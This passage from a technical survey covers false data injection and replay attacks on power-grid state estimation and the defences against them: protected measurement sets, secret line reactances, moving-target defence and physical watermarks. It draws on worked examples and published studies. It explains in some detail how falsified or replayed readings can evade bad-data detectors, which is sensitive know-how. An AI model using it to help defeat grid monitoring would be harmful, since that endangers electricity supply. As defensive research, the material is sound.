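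Disrupting the estimator may also be easier than deceiving it. In *On the Security of Distributed Power System State Estimation under Targeted Attacks*, Vuković and Dán studied neighbouring control centres that each estimate their own region and exchange values for the buses on the border. They divided the 118-bus network into six regions and let an attacker tamper with the values one compromised centre sent and received. Strong enough attacks stopped the calculation from converging, which left the operators without an estimate. In other cases it converged with errors of up to 30%, and bad-data detection could not locate the source.

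The objection is strongest when the attacker wants immediate damage. A missing estimate or an open breaker attracts attention at once, and operators can respond by telephone or by sending crews. A false estimate that looks normal could persist much longer, so it would suit an attacker who needs time or wants to profit unnoticed from distorted electricity prices. The objection is also weaker if the attacker can learn from readings, because they then need less prior knowledge. But they still need the same access, and it remains unclear why an attacker who has it would use it this way.

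### What attackers have done in practice

The attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 fits the objection well. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, described it in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). Intruders at three regional distribution companies opened breakers by remote control, apparently with stolen login details, and about 225,000 customers lost power. They also erased some of the companies' computers and damaged software on substation communication devices, making it harder to restore service. The operators lost much of their view of the grid, and they could tell that they had. ICS-CERT reported no falsified meter readings and no evasion of a bad-data detector.

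*Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attackers spent months gathering operational details. They may well have been able to learn a good deal about the companies' measurements in that time, but they used their access to send commands.

Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of falsified sensor data. According to Ralph Langner's analysis of its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the valves, so both the operators and the automatic alarms received normal readings. The attackers wanted the damage to go unnoticed for a long time and put considerable effort into falsifying what the operators saw. However, the plant was not a power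 grid, and the replayed values did not have to pass a state estimator's residual test.

It probably could have passed one. A complete set of old grid readings comes from a state the grid was really in, so it fits the measurement model as long as the layout has not changed. An attacker who replays it needs no knowledge of H but has to replace the readings of the whole grid, or of a part that the remaining meters do not contradict. (Engineers have proposed watermarks, secret signals added to control commands, to expose such replays.)

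The North American blackout of 2003 also appears in this literature, but it did not involve deception. Teixeira and colleagues attribute it to "misuse of the SCADA systems", whereas the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no evidence that malicious actors caused or contributed to it. At FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines failed first, the alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14, and operators did not realise for more than an hour that they were no longer receiving alarms. MISO's estimator failed because of an outdated grid model and a trigger left switched off, not because of false readings.

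There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone getting falsified readings past the bad-data detector of a working grid. Public statistics do little to settle whether this has happened. Reda, Anwar and Mahmood (2021), in *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, report 283 "cyberattack incidents" in the energy sector in 2019, but they introduce the same figures as counts of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in products, not attacks. Neither kind of count would identify false data injection.

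Power companies and governments also keep many investigations confidential, and a successful injection would by definition raise no alarm. Investigators would have to find it some other way, for example through malicious software on a server or a local gauge reading that differed from the control room's. Because a major blackout prompts a thorough investigation, the lack of cases is fairly good evidence that no one has used this method to cause one, but it is poor evidence about brief or small manipulations, which might leave nothing to investigate. The known attacks are also a biased sample, since attackers who open breakers are certain to be noticed. A single confirmed case would show that the method can work outside a laboratory, but not how many others had gone undetected.

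## Measurements the attacker cannot alter

To hide a false state, an attacker has to alter every reading that would contradict it. A utility can try to prevent this by guarding some meters, filming them or sending their readings over tamper-proof links. A large grid has too many meters to protect them all, so researchers have asked how few need protection. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) showed that, for the linear model, protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient.

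### Basic measurement sets

A basic measurement set is a set of readings that determines every state variable and contains no redundant readings. If there are n state variables, it contains exactly n readings. Each reading supplies one equation, and fewer than n equations cannot fix n unknowns. Any larger set that determines the state has at least one redundant reading, and engineers can drop such readings until n remain. Not every choice of n meters works, because some meters, such as two on the same line, supply the same equation.

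The proof uses the observability condition for a hidden attack to determine which meters the defender must protect. Let H_P be the rows of H that belong to the protected meters. An alteration Hc leaves their readings unchanged only if H_P c = 0. If the protected meters include a basic set, the only solution is c = 0, so any error in the estimate would change at least one protected reading. If they do not include one, an attacker who controls the other meters can use a nonzero solution. The argument holds even if the attacker knows H exactly and which meters are protected.

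The three-meter example has one unknown, so a basic set is a single meter. Suppose the utility protects the third meter and an attacker raises the other two by 3. The residual norm is 2.45 and the alarm sounds, as in the earlier case of two faulty meters.

The alarm alone does not correct the estimate. The usual routine would again discard the third meter, the only uncorrupted one, and produce an estimate of 13.0. Engineers therefore have to specify which readings the software must keep. The software would then remove the first meter, find that the other two still disagree, remove the second, and return to an estimate of 10.0.

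Small errors can still go undetected because the detector tolerates some noise. With the third meter protected, an attacker can move the estimate by about 0.2 before the norm reaches the threshold.

### Why ordinary extra meters are not enough

A utility could instead install more meters without protecting them. In the example, two more meters would force the attacker to alter five readings instead of three, but an attacker who controlled all five could still cause any error. With one protected meter, the number of other meters the attacker controls no longer matters.

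In a full-sized grid, extra meters may not make an attack much harder. Dán and Sandberg studied versions of the IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus networks with 54 and 490 readings, which is more redundancy than real grids normally have. In both networks, an attacker could still falsify most individual readings by altering only six others each time. A meter makes an attack harder only if the attack would change its reading, and most meters are too far from the target for that.

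Ordinary meters are still useful alongside protected ones. A basic set of protected meters has no surplus readings, so if one broke, the fault would go unnoticed. Comparing the protected meters' readings with those from unprotected meters can reveal it.

### Choosing meters on a limited budget

A large grid has hundreds of state variables, so a full basic set may be more than a utility can afford. Researchers have mainly proposed using a smaller budget either to make every attack harder or to make attacks on the most important parts of the grid impossible.

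*Strategic Protection Against Data Injection Attacks on Power Grids* (Kim and Poor, 2011) presents a method that aims to make an attacker alter at least a set minimum number of meters to falsify the state at any bus. The method simulates an attack on each bus and counts how often each meter appears in attacks that fall below the minimum. It adds the meter that appears most often to the protected set, then repeats the simulation until every attack it finds requires at least the minimum number of meters. This "greedy" approach does not always find the smallest protected set, but checking every possible set would take far too long.

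*Coordinated Data-Injection Attack and Detection in the Smart Grid* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2012), an overview that Kim and Poor co-wrote, gives results for networks of 30, 57, 118 and 300 buses. Protecting up to 10% of the readings forced the attacker to control only a few more meters. Beyond that, the benefit grew faster. With 25% of the readings protected in the 57-bus network, the attacker had to control at least 15 meters, five times as many as without protection. The researchers suggest that the benefit grows slowly at first because the grid's layout is sparse, so many state variables affect only a few readings and one protected meter helps only the few buses near it.

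The figure of 15 is uncertain. Finding the smallest set of meters for an attack is a hard problem, so the simulated attacker used an approximate search, and a better search might find an attack that needs fewer meters.

Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, instead looked for the fewest meters that would completely protect chosen state variables, such as the voltage angles at critical substations. They proved that a set of protected meters does this if and only if its readings determine those variables. The problem then becomes drawing a tree on the map of the grid that connects the reference bus, whose angle is zero by definition, to every bus the utility wants to protect. Each line in the tree needs its own protected meter.

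A protected flow meter determines the difference between the angles at the two ends of its line, so a chain of such meters determines each angle in turn, starting from the reference bus. If an attacker tries to raise the angles of a group of buses by the same amount, the flows inside the group do not change, so only the meters along its boundary need false readings. But a protected chain from the reference bus to any bus in the group must cross that boundary, and the protected meter at the crossing will contradict the false readings. A meter that measures the total power entering the grid at a bus can also be part of the tree, but its reading depends on the angles at all neighbouring buses, so the tree must include those buses too.

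Bi and Zhang calculated the smallest protected sets for randomly chosen buses in a 57-bus network with 80 meters and 56 unknown angles. The table gives averages over 50 trials, except for the last row, which follows from the theorem.

| Angles the utility wants to protect | Protected meters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 18.2 |
| 9 | 25.4 |
| 19 | 34.6 |
| 29 | 40.7 |
| 49 | 51.8 |
| 56 (all) | 56 |

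The first angle is expensive to protect because the chain has to run all the way from the reference bus. The chain also protects the buses along the way, and later angles cost less because much of the tree is already in place. Utilities can therefore start with the most important buses and extend the tree as money allows. The final total is still one meter for each state variable.

Finding the smallest tree can take a computer a long time. The exact method needed about five minutes for the 118-bus network, and Bi and Zhang projected more than five days for the 300-bus network. A faster approximate method took under two seconds on the 300-bus network, and in the 57-bus trials its best setting required about one extra meter on average. Sou (2018), in *Protection Placement for State Estimation Measurement Data Integrity*, later found exact solutions for protecting entire grids of more than 2,000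 buses, typically within a few minutes on an ordinary PC. The calculation is therefore unlikely to hold a utility back.

These results use the linear model. Bi and Zhang argue that the same trees still work with a nonlinear estimator if the attacker falsifies only the voltage angles. If the attacker also falsifies the voltage magnitudes, they say only that the method may remain valid and that the protected set may no longer be the smallest. The choice of meters also depends on which lines are in service. When crews switch off a line in the tree, its flow meter reads zero whatever the angles are, which breaks the chain of measurements linking the angles.

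### Protecting whole substations

A utility may be able to protect all of a substation's readings together, because one remote terminal unit usually sends them. Dán and Sandberg compared protecting whole substations with protecting individual meters. Full protection of the 14-bus network took four substations or 13 individual meters, and full protection of the 118-bus network took 34 substations or 117 meters.

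The choice of substations matters as much as their number. Every unprotected substation must be next to a protected one, or an attacker could falsify the state there without touching a protected reading. Meeting this condition does not rule out every attack. Dán and Sandberg found another set of four substations in the 14-bus network that met it but still allowed an attack through three unprotected substations and eight readings.

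Partial protection also worked poorly when Dán and Sandberg measured an attack by the number of substations it required. In the 118-bus network, the easiest attacks still required only a few substations even when protection was almost complete. Dán and Sandberg concluded that full protection is desirable in this case if all the readings are equally important. For a utility on a small budget, this is less encouraging than Kim and Poor's fivefold increase, but the two studies measure the attacker's effort differently. If an intruder who breaks into one substation can alter everything there, the number of substations is the more relevant measure.

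### Phasor measurement units

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the size and angle of a voltage directly and timestamps each reading so that it can be compared with readings from distant PMUs. A protected PMU therefore determines the state at its bus without relying on a chain of other meters. Bi and Zhang represent such a PMU as a protected flow meter on an imaginary line from its bus to the reference bus. In their seven-bus example, one protected PMU and one protected flow meter are enough to protect a bus next to the PMU.

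Some PMUs also measure the currents on the lines that meet at their bus, so engineers can calculate the voltages at the neighbouring buses. Sou assumes that PMUs do this and counts each one as protecting its own bus and all its neighbours. If so, 32 protected PMUs would be enough for the 118-bus network, because Dán and Sandberg found 32 substations such that every other substation is next to at least one of them. That is far fewer than 117 protected meters, although each PMU costs more than an ordinary meter.

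Cui and colleagues describe PMUs as inherently robust against false data, because their readings are synchronised and usually travel over encrypted links. But the synchronisation comes from GPS, and fake satellite signals can give a civilian receiver the wrong time. In a 60-hertz grid, a voltage completes a cycle in 16.7 milliseconds, so a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by about 22 degrees. Encryption does not prevent this, because the angle is already wrong when the PMU encrypts it. The results for "secure" PMUs depend on the assumption that an attacker cannot interfere with the clock.

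### How protected a protected meter is

All of these guarantees assume that the attacker cannot alter a protected reading, just as a tamper-resistant log is useful for monitoring an AI agent only if the agent cannot edit it. The proofs represent this protection by setting aᵢ = 0 for each protected meter. A utility has to achieve it with equipment, and each safeguard covers only part of the route a reading takes from the grid to the estimator.

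Encryption combined with authentication can expose changes made to a reading between the substation and the control centre, but it does not protect against tampering with the meter or its wiring, because the substation then encrypts a false value. Nor does it protect the reading after decryption. In their 2010 experiment, Teixeira and colleagues wrote false values directly into the control-room database, so encrypted links to the substations would not have changed the result.

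A basic set is also fragile because it has no spare readings. If an attacker alters one of the n protected readings, the remaining n − 1 equations have a nonzero solution c. In the linear model, an attacker who also controls the necessary unprotected meters can then cause an undetected error of any size, although the error must follow one fixed pattern across the grid. To withstand the loss of any one protected reading, a utility would have to protect enough meters that the remaining protected ones still include a basic set, whichever reading is lost. In the three-meter example, that means protecting two meters instead of one.

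Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, call absolute protection "too strong for real applications". They assume instead that a meter costs more to compromise the more a utility spends on protecting it. The attacker picks the cheapest state variable to falsify, and the utility distributes its budget so that falsifying even that variable costs more than the attacker can afford.

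Spreading the money over more meters can be more efficient than concentrating it, because an attack may require altering several partly defended meters, and the attacker has to pay for each one. In a five-bus example with ten meters, the utility needed two units of budget if it defended two meters, 1.5 units if it defended three, and 1.33 units if it defended four.

Deng and colleagues found that this approach required far fewer meters than a basic set:

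| IEEE network | Readings | Size of a basic set | Fewest meters defended by Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| 14-bus | 34 | 13 | 4 |
| 30-bus | 71 | 29 | 10 |
| 118-bus | 304 | 117 | 31 |
| 300-bus | 711 | 299 | 87 |

The saving comes mostly from a weaker guarantee. Deng and colleagues consider only attacks that falsify one state variable at a time, arguing that these give the attacker the most freedom. They acknowledge that an attack on several variables might require fewer resources, because the changes can cancel out at some meters. The theorem of Bobba and colleagues implies that this is always possible here. In the 14-bus network, four defended meters supply four equations for 13 unknowns, so some combinations of errors leave all four readings unchanged. In the model, those attacks would require no resources, since altering an undefended meter requires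 none. It is realistic to treat protection as a matter of degree, but a utility should not consider 31 defended meters in the 118-bus network equivalent to 117.

An incomplete set of protected sensors can still improve detection when the control room has other information. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) combines protected readings with the tendency of neighbouring buses to be in similar states. In simulations, using the locations of the protected sensors increased the probability of detection by up to 30% compared with earlier detectors of this type, at the same false-alarm rate. However, an attacker might be able to choose an error that keeps neighbouring states similar.

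### Costs and deployment

These researchers usually give cost as the reason for protecting only some of the meters. Cui and colleagues describe protected measurement points as expensive to install and maintain, and Deng and colleagues call the cost of defence infrastructure a major hindrance to large-scale use. In 2010, Dán and Sandberg wrote that measurement devices capable of encryption seemed to be rare. But researchers mostly express cost as a number of meters or in arbitrary units. Bi and Zhang, for example, assume that every meter costs the same to protect, which is unlikely when one is in a staffed substation and another is at a remote site. *Realistic measurement protection schemes against false data injection attacks on state estimators* proposes choosing meters by return on investment. To do this, a utility would need actual prices and an estimate of the damage an attack could do.

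*‘Known Secure Sensor Measurements’ for Critical Infrastructure Systems* (McQueen and Giani, 2011) describes a low-cost method for detecting a falsified system state from physical measurements. They intended it for new control systems and for gradual upgrades of existing ones, but presented their work as a first investigation.

PMUs are in regular use, though utilities did not install them primarily to stop false data. Bi and Zhang report that deployment was slow from the 1980s until a series of severe blackouts, and that in 2013 the available PMUs still could not determine the state of an entire grid without conventional meters. There appears to be no public account of a utility protecting a complete basic set against tampering, or of such a set exposing an attack. The theorem is sound for the linear model, and simulations have shown how to choose the meters, but little published field evidence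 supports its main assumption that an attacker cannot alter the protected readings.

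## Secrets, changing grids and hidden test signals

A utility that cannot secure enough meters against an attacker can still try to hide which false readings would look consistent. It can keep the reactances of some lines secret. It can also change those reactances from time to time, which engineers call moving-target defence, or add a secret random signal, called a watermark, to its control commands and check for its effect in the readings. None of these methods requires a tamper-proof meter, but each relies on a secret that the attacker may later discover.

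### Keeping line reactances secret

In the linear model, the power flow on a line equals the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance. An attacker who falsifies an angle must also change the flow readings on neighbouring lines by matching amounts, but cannot calculate the right amount for a line without knowing its reactance. Bi and Zhang (2014) report in *Using Covert Topological Information for Defense Against Malicious Attacks* that a utility can therefore protect any set of state variables by hiding the exact reactances of a suitable set of lines.

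The lines with secret reactances form the same kind of tree as protected meters, with a chain of secret lines from the reference bus to each bus the utility wants to protect. An attacker who doesn't know a line's reactance can avoid needing it only by shifting the angles at both ends equally, which keeps the flow on the line the same. Because the reference bus's angle is fixed, the attacker can't shift the angle at any bus along the chain.

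Secrecy alone may cost too much or leave some buses exposed, so the 2014 paper also combines it with protected meters and calculates the cheapest mix. The researchers tested the method on standard IEEE networks, using the linear model. In *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*, Bi and Zhang (2016) add that a simple tree no longer describes the problem when the estimator is nonlinear, although tree-like structures may still be useful.

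Li and colleagues showed that, in the linear model, the residual test checks only closed loops of lines, so keeping a line's reactance secret gives no protection if the line is outside every loop, such as the only line to a remote bus. An attacker can falsify the flow on that line without knowing its reactance, but will not know exactly how large the resulting angle error will be.

On other lines, the protection depends on how inaccurate the attacker's guesses are. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, small alterations could pass the test even when the attacker's parameters were somewhat wrong. A fixed secret also protects less over time, because it leaves the same pattern in every set of readings, and an attacker can learn that pattern by eavesdropping. A utility has no obvious way to notice when this has happened.

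### Changing the measurement model on purpose

Utilities can change a line's reactance with D-FACTS (distributed flexible AC transmission system) devices. These are small enough to hang from the power line, and a remote control station can send them commands. Utilities use them to steer power away from overloaded lines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana and Yau, 2018) reports that networks are installing more of them because they are cheap and easy to deploy.

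When the control room changes some reactances, the measurement model changes from H to H′. The estimator receives the new model, but the attacker still has the old one and inserts the alteration Hc. The residual becomes

rₐ = r + S′Hc

where S′ is the matrix from the residual formula, recalculated for H′. The second term disappears only if the old alteration also happens to fit the new grid.

Suppose the utility changes the three-meter system so that the third meter responds 1.2 times as strongly as before. The unaltered readings are now 10.1, 9.9 and 12.0, but the estimate is still 10.0 and the alarm threshold is still 0.245. The table shows what happens when an attacker alters all three readings.

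| Model the attacker uses | Amounts added | Error in the estimate | Norm of the residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3, 3, 3 | 2.8 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Old | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | No |
| New | 3, 3, 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.141 | No |

Before the change, adding 3 to every reading left the norm at 0.141. After the change, the detector catches that shift but still misses a shift of 1. Changing one meter by 20% makes the new model only slightly different from the old one, so only about 9% of the alteration shows up in the residual, and noise can hide that much if the alteration is small. With fresh noise each time, the detector would catch the shift of 3 about 99 times in 100 and the shift of 1 about one time in four. An attacker who has learned the new factor can add 3, 3 and 3.6 to the readings and stay as well hidden as before.

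The choice of what to change matters too. If all three meters responded 1.2 times as strongly, the readings would be quite different, but adding the same amount to each reading would still fit. Adding 3 to each would leave the norm at 0.141 and move the estimate by 2.5.

### Why random changes give no guarantee

Early proposals for moving-target defence changed the reactances of randomly chosen lines by random amounts. Lakshminarayana and Yau show the weakness of this approach in a four-bus, four-line network. They changed one reactance at a time by 20% and tested two attacks calculated from the old model. One attack shifted the angles at three buses equally, and the other shifted the angle at a single bus. They left out measurement noise, so any residual above zero would reveal an attack.

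| Line changed | Residual when three angles shift | Residual when one angle shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.87 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.82 |

Each change exposes one attack and misses the other completely, because changing a line's reactance does not reveal an attack that leaves the flow on that line unaltered. The utility does not know which attack is coming, so it cannot tell which of the four changes to make.

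The researchers then tested the IEEE 14-bus network, with devices on six of its 20 lines. They tried 500 random sets of changes, kept within 2% of the optimum as in earlier work. For each set, they counted the old-model attacks that the detector would have at least a 90% chance of catching. In fewer than a tenth of the sets, that count reached 90% of the attacks.

Their own method deliberately chooses changes that make a large angle between the readings the old grid could produce and those the new grid can produce. In the ideal case the two are perpendicular, and an alteration based on the old model appears in the residual at full size. In the three-meter example they are only about 5 degrees apart. In the 14-bus simulations, at an angle of about 25 degrees, the probability of detection was above 95% for 97% of the attacks. Part of this improvement probably comes from larger changes, since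 the devices could raise or lower a reactance by up to 50%.

The 97% figure applies to attacks drawn at random. Changing six lines can expose at most six of the 13 independent ways to falsify the angles in this network, so at least seven remain completely hidden whatever the settings. A random attack almost never uses only these hidden ways. But D-FACTS devices are visible from outside, and an attacker who knows which lines have them could use only the hidden ways deliberately.

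### Conditions for stopping every outdated attack

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks*, asked when a change of reactances exposes every attack built on the old values. They call such a defence complete. For a linear model with l lines and n unknown angles, they prove that it is possible only if

l ≥ 2n

and the utility changes the reactances of more than n lines, which together touch every bus.

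The first condition comes from counting loops. A connected grid has l − n independent loops, each of which gives one equation. An alteration must satisfy l − n equations with the old reactances to fit the old grid, and another l − n with the new reactances to stay hidden after the change. The attacker has l line flows to falsify, so if 2(l − n) is smaller than l, there are more unknowns than equations and some nonzero alteration satisfies them all. Preventing this requires 2(l − n) ≥ l, which is the same as l ≥ 2n.

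The condition on buses is needed because, if no changed line touches a bus, the attacker can shift the angle at that bus alone and the old calculation is still correct. The number of changed lines matters because the attacker starts with n independent ways of hiding an attack, and each changed line removes at most one. By this reasoning, n changed lines should be enough in a favourable grid. Zhang and colleagues write "more than n", but in one of their examples, with three unknown angles, changing three lines is sufficient. Lakshminarayana and colleagues also give the requirement as at least n in their survey.

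Few grids meet the first condition. Of 41 test networks supplied with MATPOWER, a widely used simulation package, Zhang and colleagues found only three with enough lines. The 14-bus network has 13 unknown angles, so it would need 26 lines, but it has 20. Even when Zhang and colleagues changed every line, six independent ways of hiding an attack remained. The 118-bus network has 186 lines and 117 unknown angles, so by the same calculation at least 48 would remain.

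Complete protection is impossible if even one bus has only one line. That line belongs to no loop, so changing its reactance has no more effect than keeping it secret. When Zhang and colleagues falsified the angle at such a bus in the 14-bus network, the alarm sounded about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. The 145-bus network has 453 lines, more than the 288 required, but seven of its buses have only one line. Changing the reactance of every line still left ten ways to hide an attack.

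An incomplete defence can still catch many attacks. In the 14-bus network without noise, the detector caught more than 90% of random attacks once changes had reduced the attacker's hidden options to about 60% of the original number. Attacks on more angles were easier to catch. The researchers also changed four lines by 2 to 20% and added measurement noise. The detector then caught more than 60% of the attacks that involved a bus on one of those lines, and it caught more when the changes were larger. It caught almost none of the attacks confined to other buses.

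The size of a change therefore matters mostly because of noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that size hardly ever affects how many options an attacker has left for staying hidden when there is no noise. Noise can cause even a complete defence to miss attacks. The changed three-meter system is complete in the mathematical sense, because no nonzero alteration fits both models exactly, but it still misses a shift of 1 about three times in four.

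### Effectiveness, operating cost and hiddenness

Control rooms normally set their generators and D-FACTS devices to supply electricity at the lowest cost, so changing the reactances for security usually makes power more expensive. Lakshminarayana and Yau measured this in the 14-bus network, using New York State's electricity demand pattern from a January day in 2016. At 6 p.m., making 80% of old-model attacks detectable at least nine times in ten raised the generating cost by 0.96%, and doing the same for 90% of the attacks raised it by 2.31%.

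The extra cost was close to zero when demand was low, because the lines had spare capacity and the same generators could keep running. It rose when lines were near their limits and the changed flows forced the utility to use more expensive generators. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work that found nearly 10,000 combinations of changes in the 14-bus network that kept power losses within 1%. But the random trials showed that a change that adds little cost or power loss is not necessarily effective.

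Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the expense to an insurance premium, which the utility pays whether or not anyone attacks. They note that an undetected attack could raise generating costs by up to 28% in a similar simulation and could also trip lines. On generating costs alone, a constant 2.31% would be worth paying only if such an attack would otherwise be happening about 8% of the time. The economic case therefore depends on how likely an attack is to damage equipment or cause an outage, which the simulations do not establish.

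Utilities may also want to hide that they have changed anything. Lakshminarayana and colleagues call this hiddenness and treat it as a separate goal, because an attacker who notices a change may wait and learn the new model before acting. An attacker can look for changes the way the control room looks for bad data, by testing current readings against the old model. In the three-meter example, the untampered readings 10.1, 9.9 and 12.0 leave a residual with a norm of 1.64 under the old model. That is nearly seven times the threshold, so a single set of readings reveals the change.

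Researchers have designed hidden changes to the grid that leave the power flows as they were, so that untampered readings still fit the old model. This defence cannot be complete, because a complete defence allows no pattern of readings that fits both the old and the new model, which an attacker could use to falsify the state. A complete defence therefore cannot be hidden from anyone who knows the old model and can read the meters. Hidden changes may also become visible later, when demand shifts and the flows no longer match.

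### How quickly the grid would have to change

An attacker who learns the new reactances can evade detection again, so the utility has to change them faster than the attacker can learn them. Lakshminarayana and Yau suggest changing them about once an hour, because they estimate that learning takes a few hours. They base this on earlier simulations in which an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 sets of readings to learn the 14-bus network, and they assume that a usefully different set arrives every 5 to 10 seconds.

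Their margin is small, because an attacker collecting one set of readings every five seconds would have 500 sets in about 42 minutes. But readings taken seconds apart are usually almost the same, so learning from them would probably take longer.

These estimates assume an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the grid. Someone who already has the old model needs to find only the few values that changed. In the three-meter example, one set of genuine readings is enough, because the third meter reads 12.0 while the others average 10.0. A full-sized grid would be harder, since several lines may change at once and noise obscures small differences. Even so, the utility can't safely decide how often to make changes based on how long an attacker would take to learn the grid from scratch.

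More frequent changes cost more and disturb operations. One proposal is to have a machine-learning detector watch the readings continuously, and to change reactances only to check its alarms. After a change, the readings will fit the new model if there is no attack, but the residual test is likely to expose any alterations still based on the old model. According to Lakshminarayana and colleagues, this reduces both the number of changes and the false alarms from the learned detector. It does not help against attacks that the learned detector misses.

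The new settings must also stay secret. Lakshminarayana and Yau argue that encrypting the commands is practical because the control room sends them rarely and to only a few devices. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker has not taken over the control centre, which holds the new settings because its estimator needs a current model of the grid. An intruder who could write to the control-room database, as Teixeira and colleagues did in their experiment, might also be able to read the new reactances there.

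### A random signal that honest readings must contain

A watermark addresses a different attack, the replay of old readings that Stuxnet used. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, an announcement for a talk on the original research, compares this to intruders replaying old security camera footage. The attacker needs to know only that the system normally runs in a steady state, where old readings look like new ones.

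Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to expose such replays in 2009. The controller adds a small random number to each command it sends and keeps a record of the numbers. The equipment responds to the altered command, so the number leaves a trace in the next genuine readings. The control room calculates the expected trace and compares it with the readings. A recording contains traces of old random numbers, which are unrelated to the current ones.

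Suppose a meter normally reads 10.0, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and each secret addition immediately changes the reading by its full amount. The attacker replays four readings recorded when the additions were −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Current secret addition | Expected reading | Honest reading | Replayed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 10.35 | 9.84 |
| −0.2 | 9.8 | 9.72 | 10.24 |
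| 0.1 | 10.1 | 10.20 | 10.25 |
| −0.3 | 9.7 | 9.68 | 10.19 |

The sum of squared differences from the expected values, in units of the noise, is J = 1.9 for the genuine readings and 66.8 for the replayed ones. With four readings and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 9.49, so only the replay triggers the alarm. Without a watermark, the same recording would have given J = 1.6 and passed. Even with the watermark, the third replayed reading looks plausible because the old and new watermark values happened to be similar. The test is therefore more reliable when it uses several readings.

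Another test multiplies the readings by the response that the watermark should have produced. Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli (2017), in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems*, prove that the average product is zero if the readings are independent of the watermark. It should be positive if the readings are genuine. The test can help separate attacks from faults, because a faulty machine's readings should still respond to the watermark, even if the machine behaves oddly enough to set off the residual test. The researchers also consider randomly dropping some commands as a second secret signal, which sometimes improved detection in their numerical examples.

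### The cost of a watermark

The random additions disturb the equipment by changing the commands the controller would otherwise have chosen. A weaker watermark disturbs it less but is harder to detect in the noise. If the additions in the example had been a tenth as large, the replay would have given J = 3.4 and passed.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, work out the best compromise between detection and control performance for a linear system. They measure control performance by a standard penalty on deviations in the readings and effort spent on commands. The watermark increases this penalty in proportion to its variance. Detection depends on how much variance the watermark adds to the readings relative to the variance of ordinary noise. When a system takes several commands, the best design usually puts all the randomness into the one combination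 of them whose effect is easiest to detect for a given increase in the penalty. Their method can also learn an unknown system's behaviour while it runs and adjust the watermark accordingly.

In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to adjust the strength of the watermark signal from moment to moment, keeping it weak while operation appears normal and strengthening it when the readings begin to look suspicious. They tested this on a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mechanical system and a physical stepper motor, and report that it detected replays faster and disturbed control less than the watermarks they compared it with. The method needs a model fitted to data from normal operation and has to be tuned for each process. It also has to detect the first signs of a replay while the watermark is still weak.

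### Attackers a watermark does not stop

The watermark does not stop the attack that Liu, Ning and Reiter described. Their attacker adds Hc to the true readings instead of replacing them, so the trace of the watermark remains. Weerakkody and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the model can stay hidden in this way. They suggest encrypting the readings, so that an intruder might substitute false ones but could not read the true ones and would have nothing to add Hc to. This again assumes that at least part of the route from the meter to the estimator is secure.

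A watermark also fails if the attacker can read the commands, because the random additions are then no longer secret. Weerakkody and colleagues assume the attacker can't read them. Under that assumption, their detector exposes even an insider who knows the system's equations and generates realistic readings from a simulation, because the simulation contains the wrong random numbers.

*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, by Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, is less favourable to Mo and Sinopoli's scheme, finding that it detects only attackers who do not learn the system's model. The conclusions probably differ because the attackers can observe different things. An insider who knows the equations but cannot see current signals has to guess the watermark, whereas someone who can also see the signals may be able to work out its effect.

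*Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) also describes zero-dynamics attacks, which a watermark cannot reveal because the intruder manipulates the equipment without leaving a trace in the readings. The paper's mathematical guarantee holds only over infinite time, for an attack that never stops. In practice, the software uses a limited window of recent readings, so a short replay may end before enough evidence has accumulated.

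They point out that changing the physical system can in principle expose every type of attack they consider, including zero-dynamics attacks, but only where engineers can change it. A watermark doesn't require changing the system, but it does require a command whose effect appears in the readings. State estimation alone doesn't provide such a command, so a grid operator would have to send the signal through equipment it controls. Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe a version for local distribution grids in which inverters, the electronics that connect sources such as solar panels, slightly vary the voltage, and software checks each sensor's readings for the variation.

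### Evidence from outside simulations

None of these studies tested its defence on an operating power grid. Bi and Zhang checked their choice of secret lines on standard test networks, and the numbers for moving-target defence come from simulations of similar networks. Aftabi and colleagues tested a watermark on physical hardware, but only on a single small stepper motor, which lacks the many interacting generators and loads of a grid.

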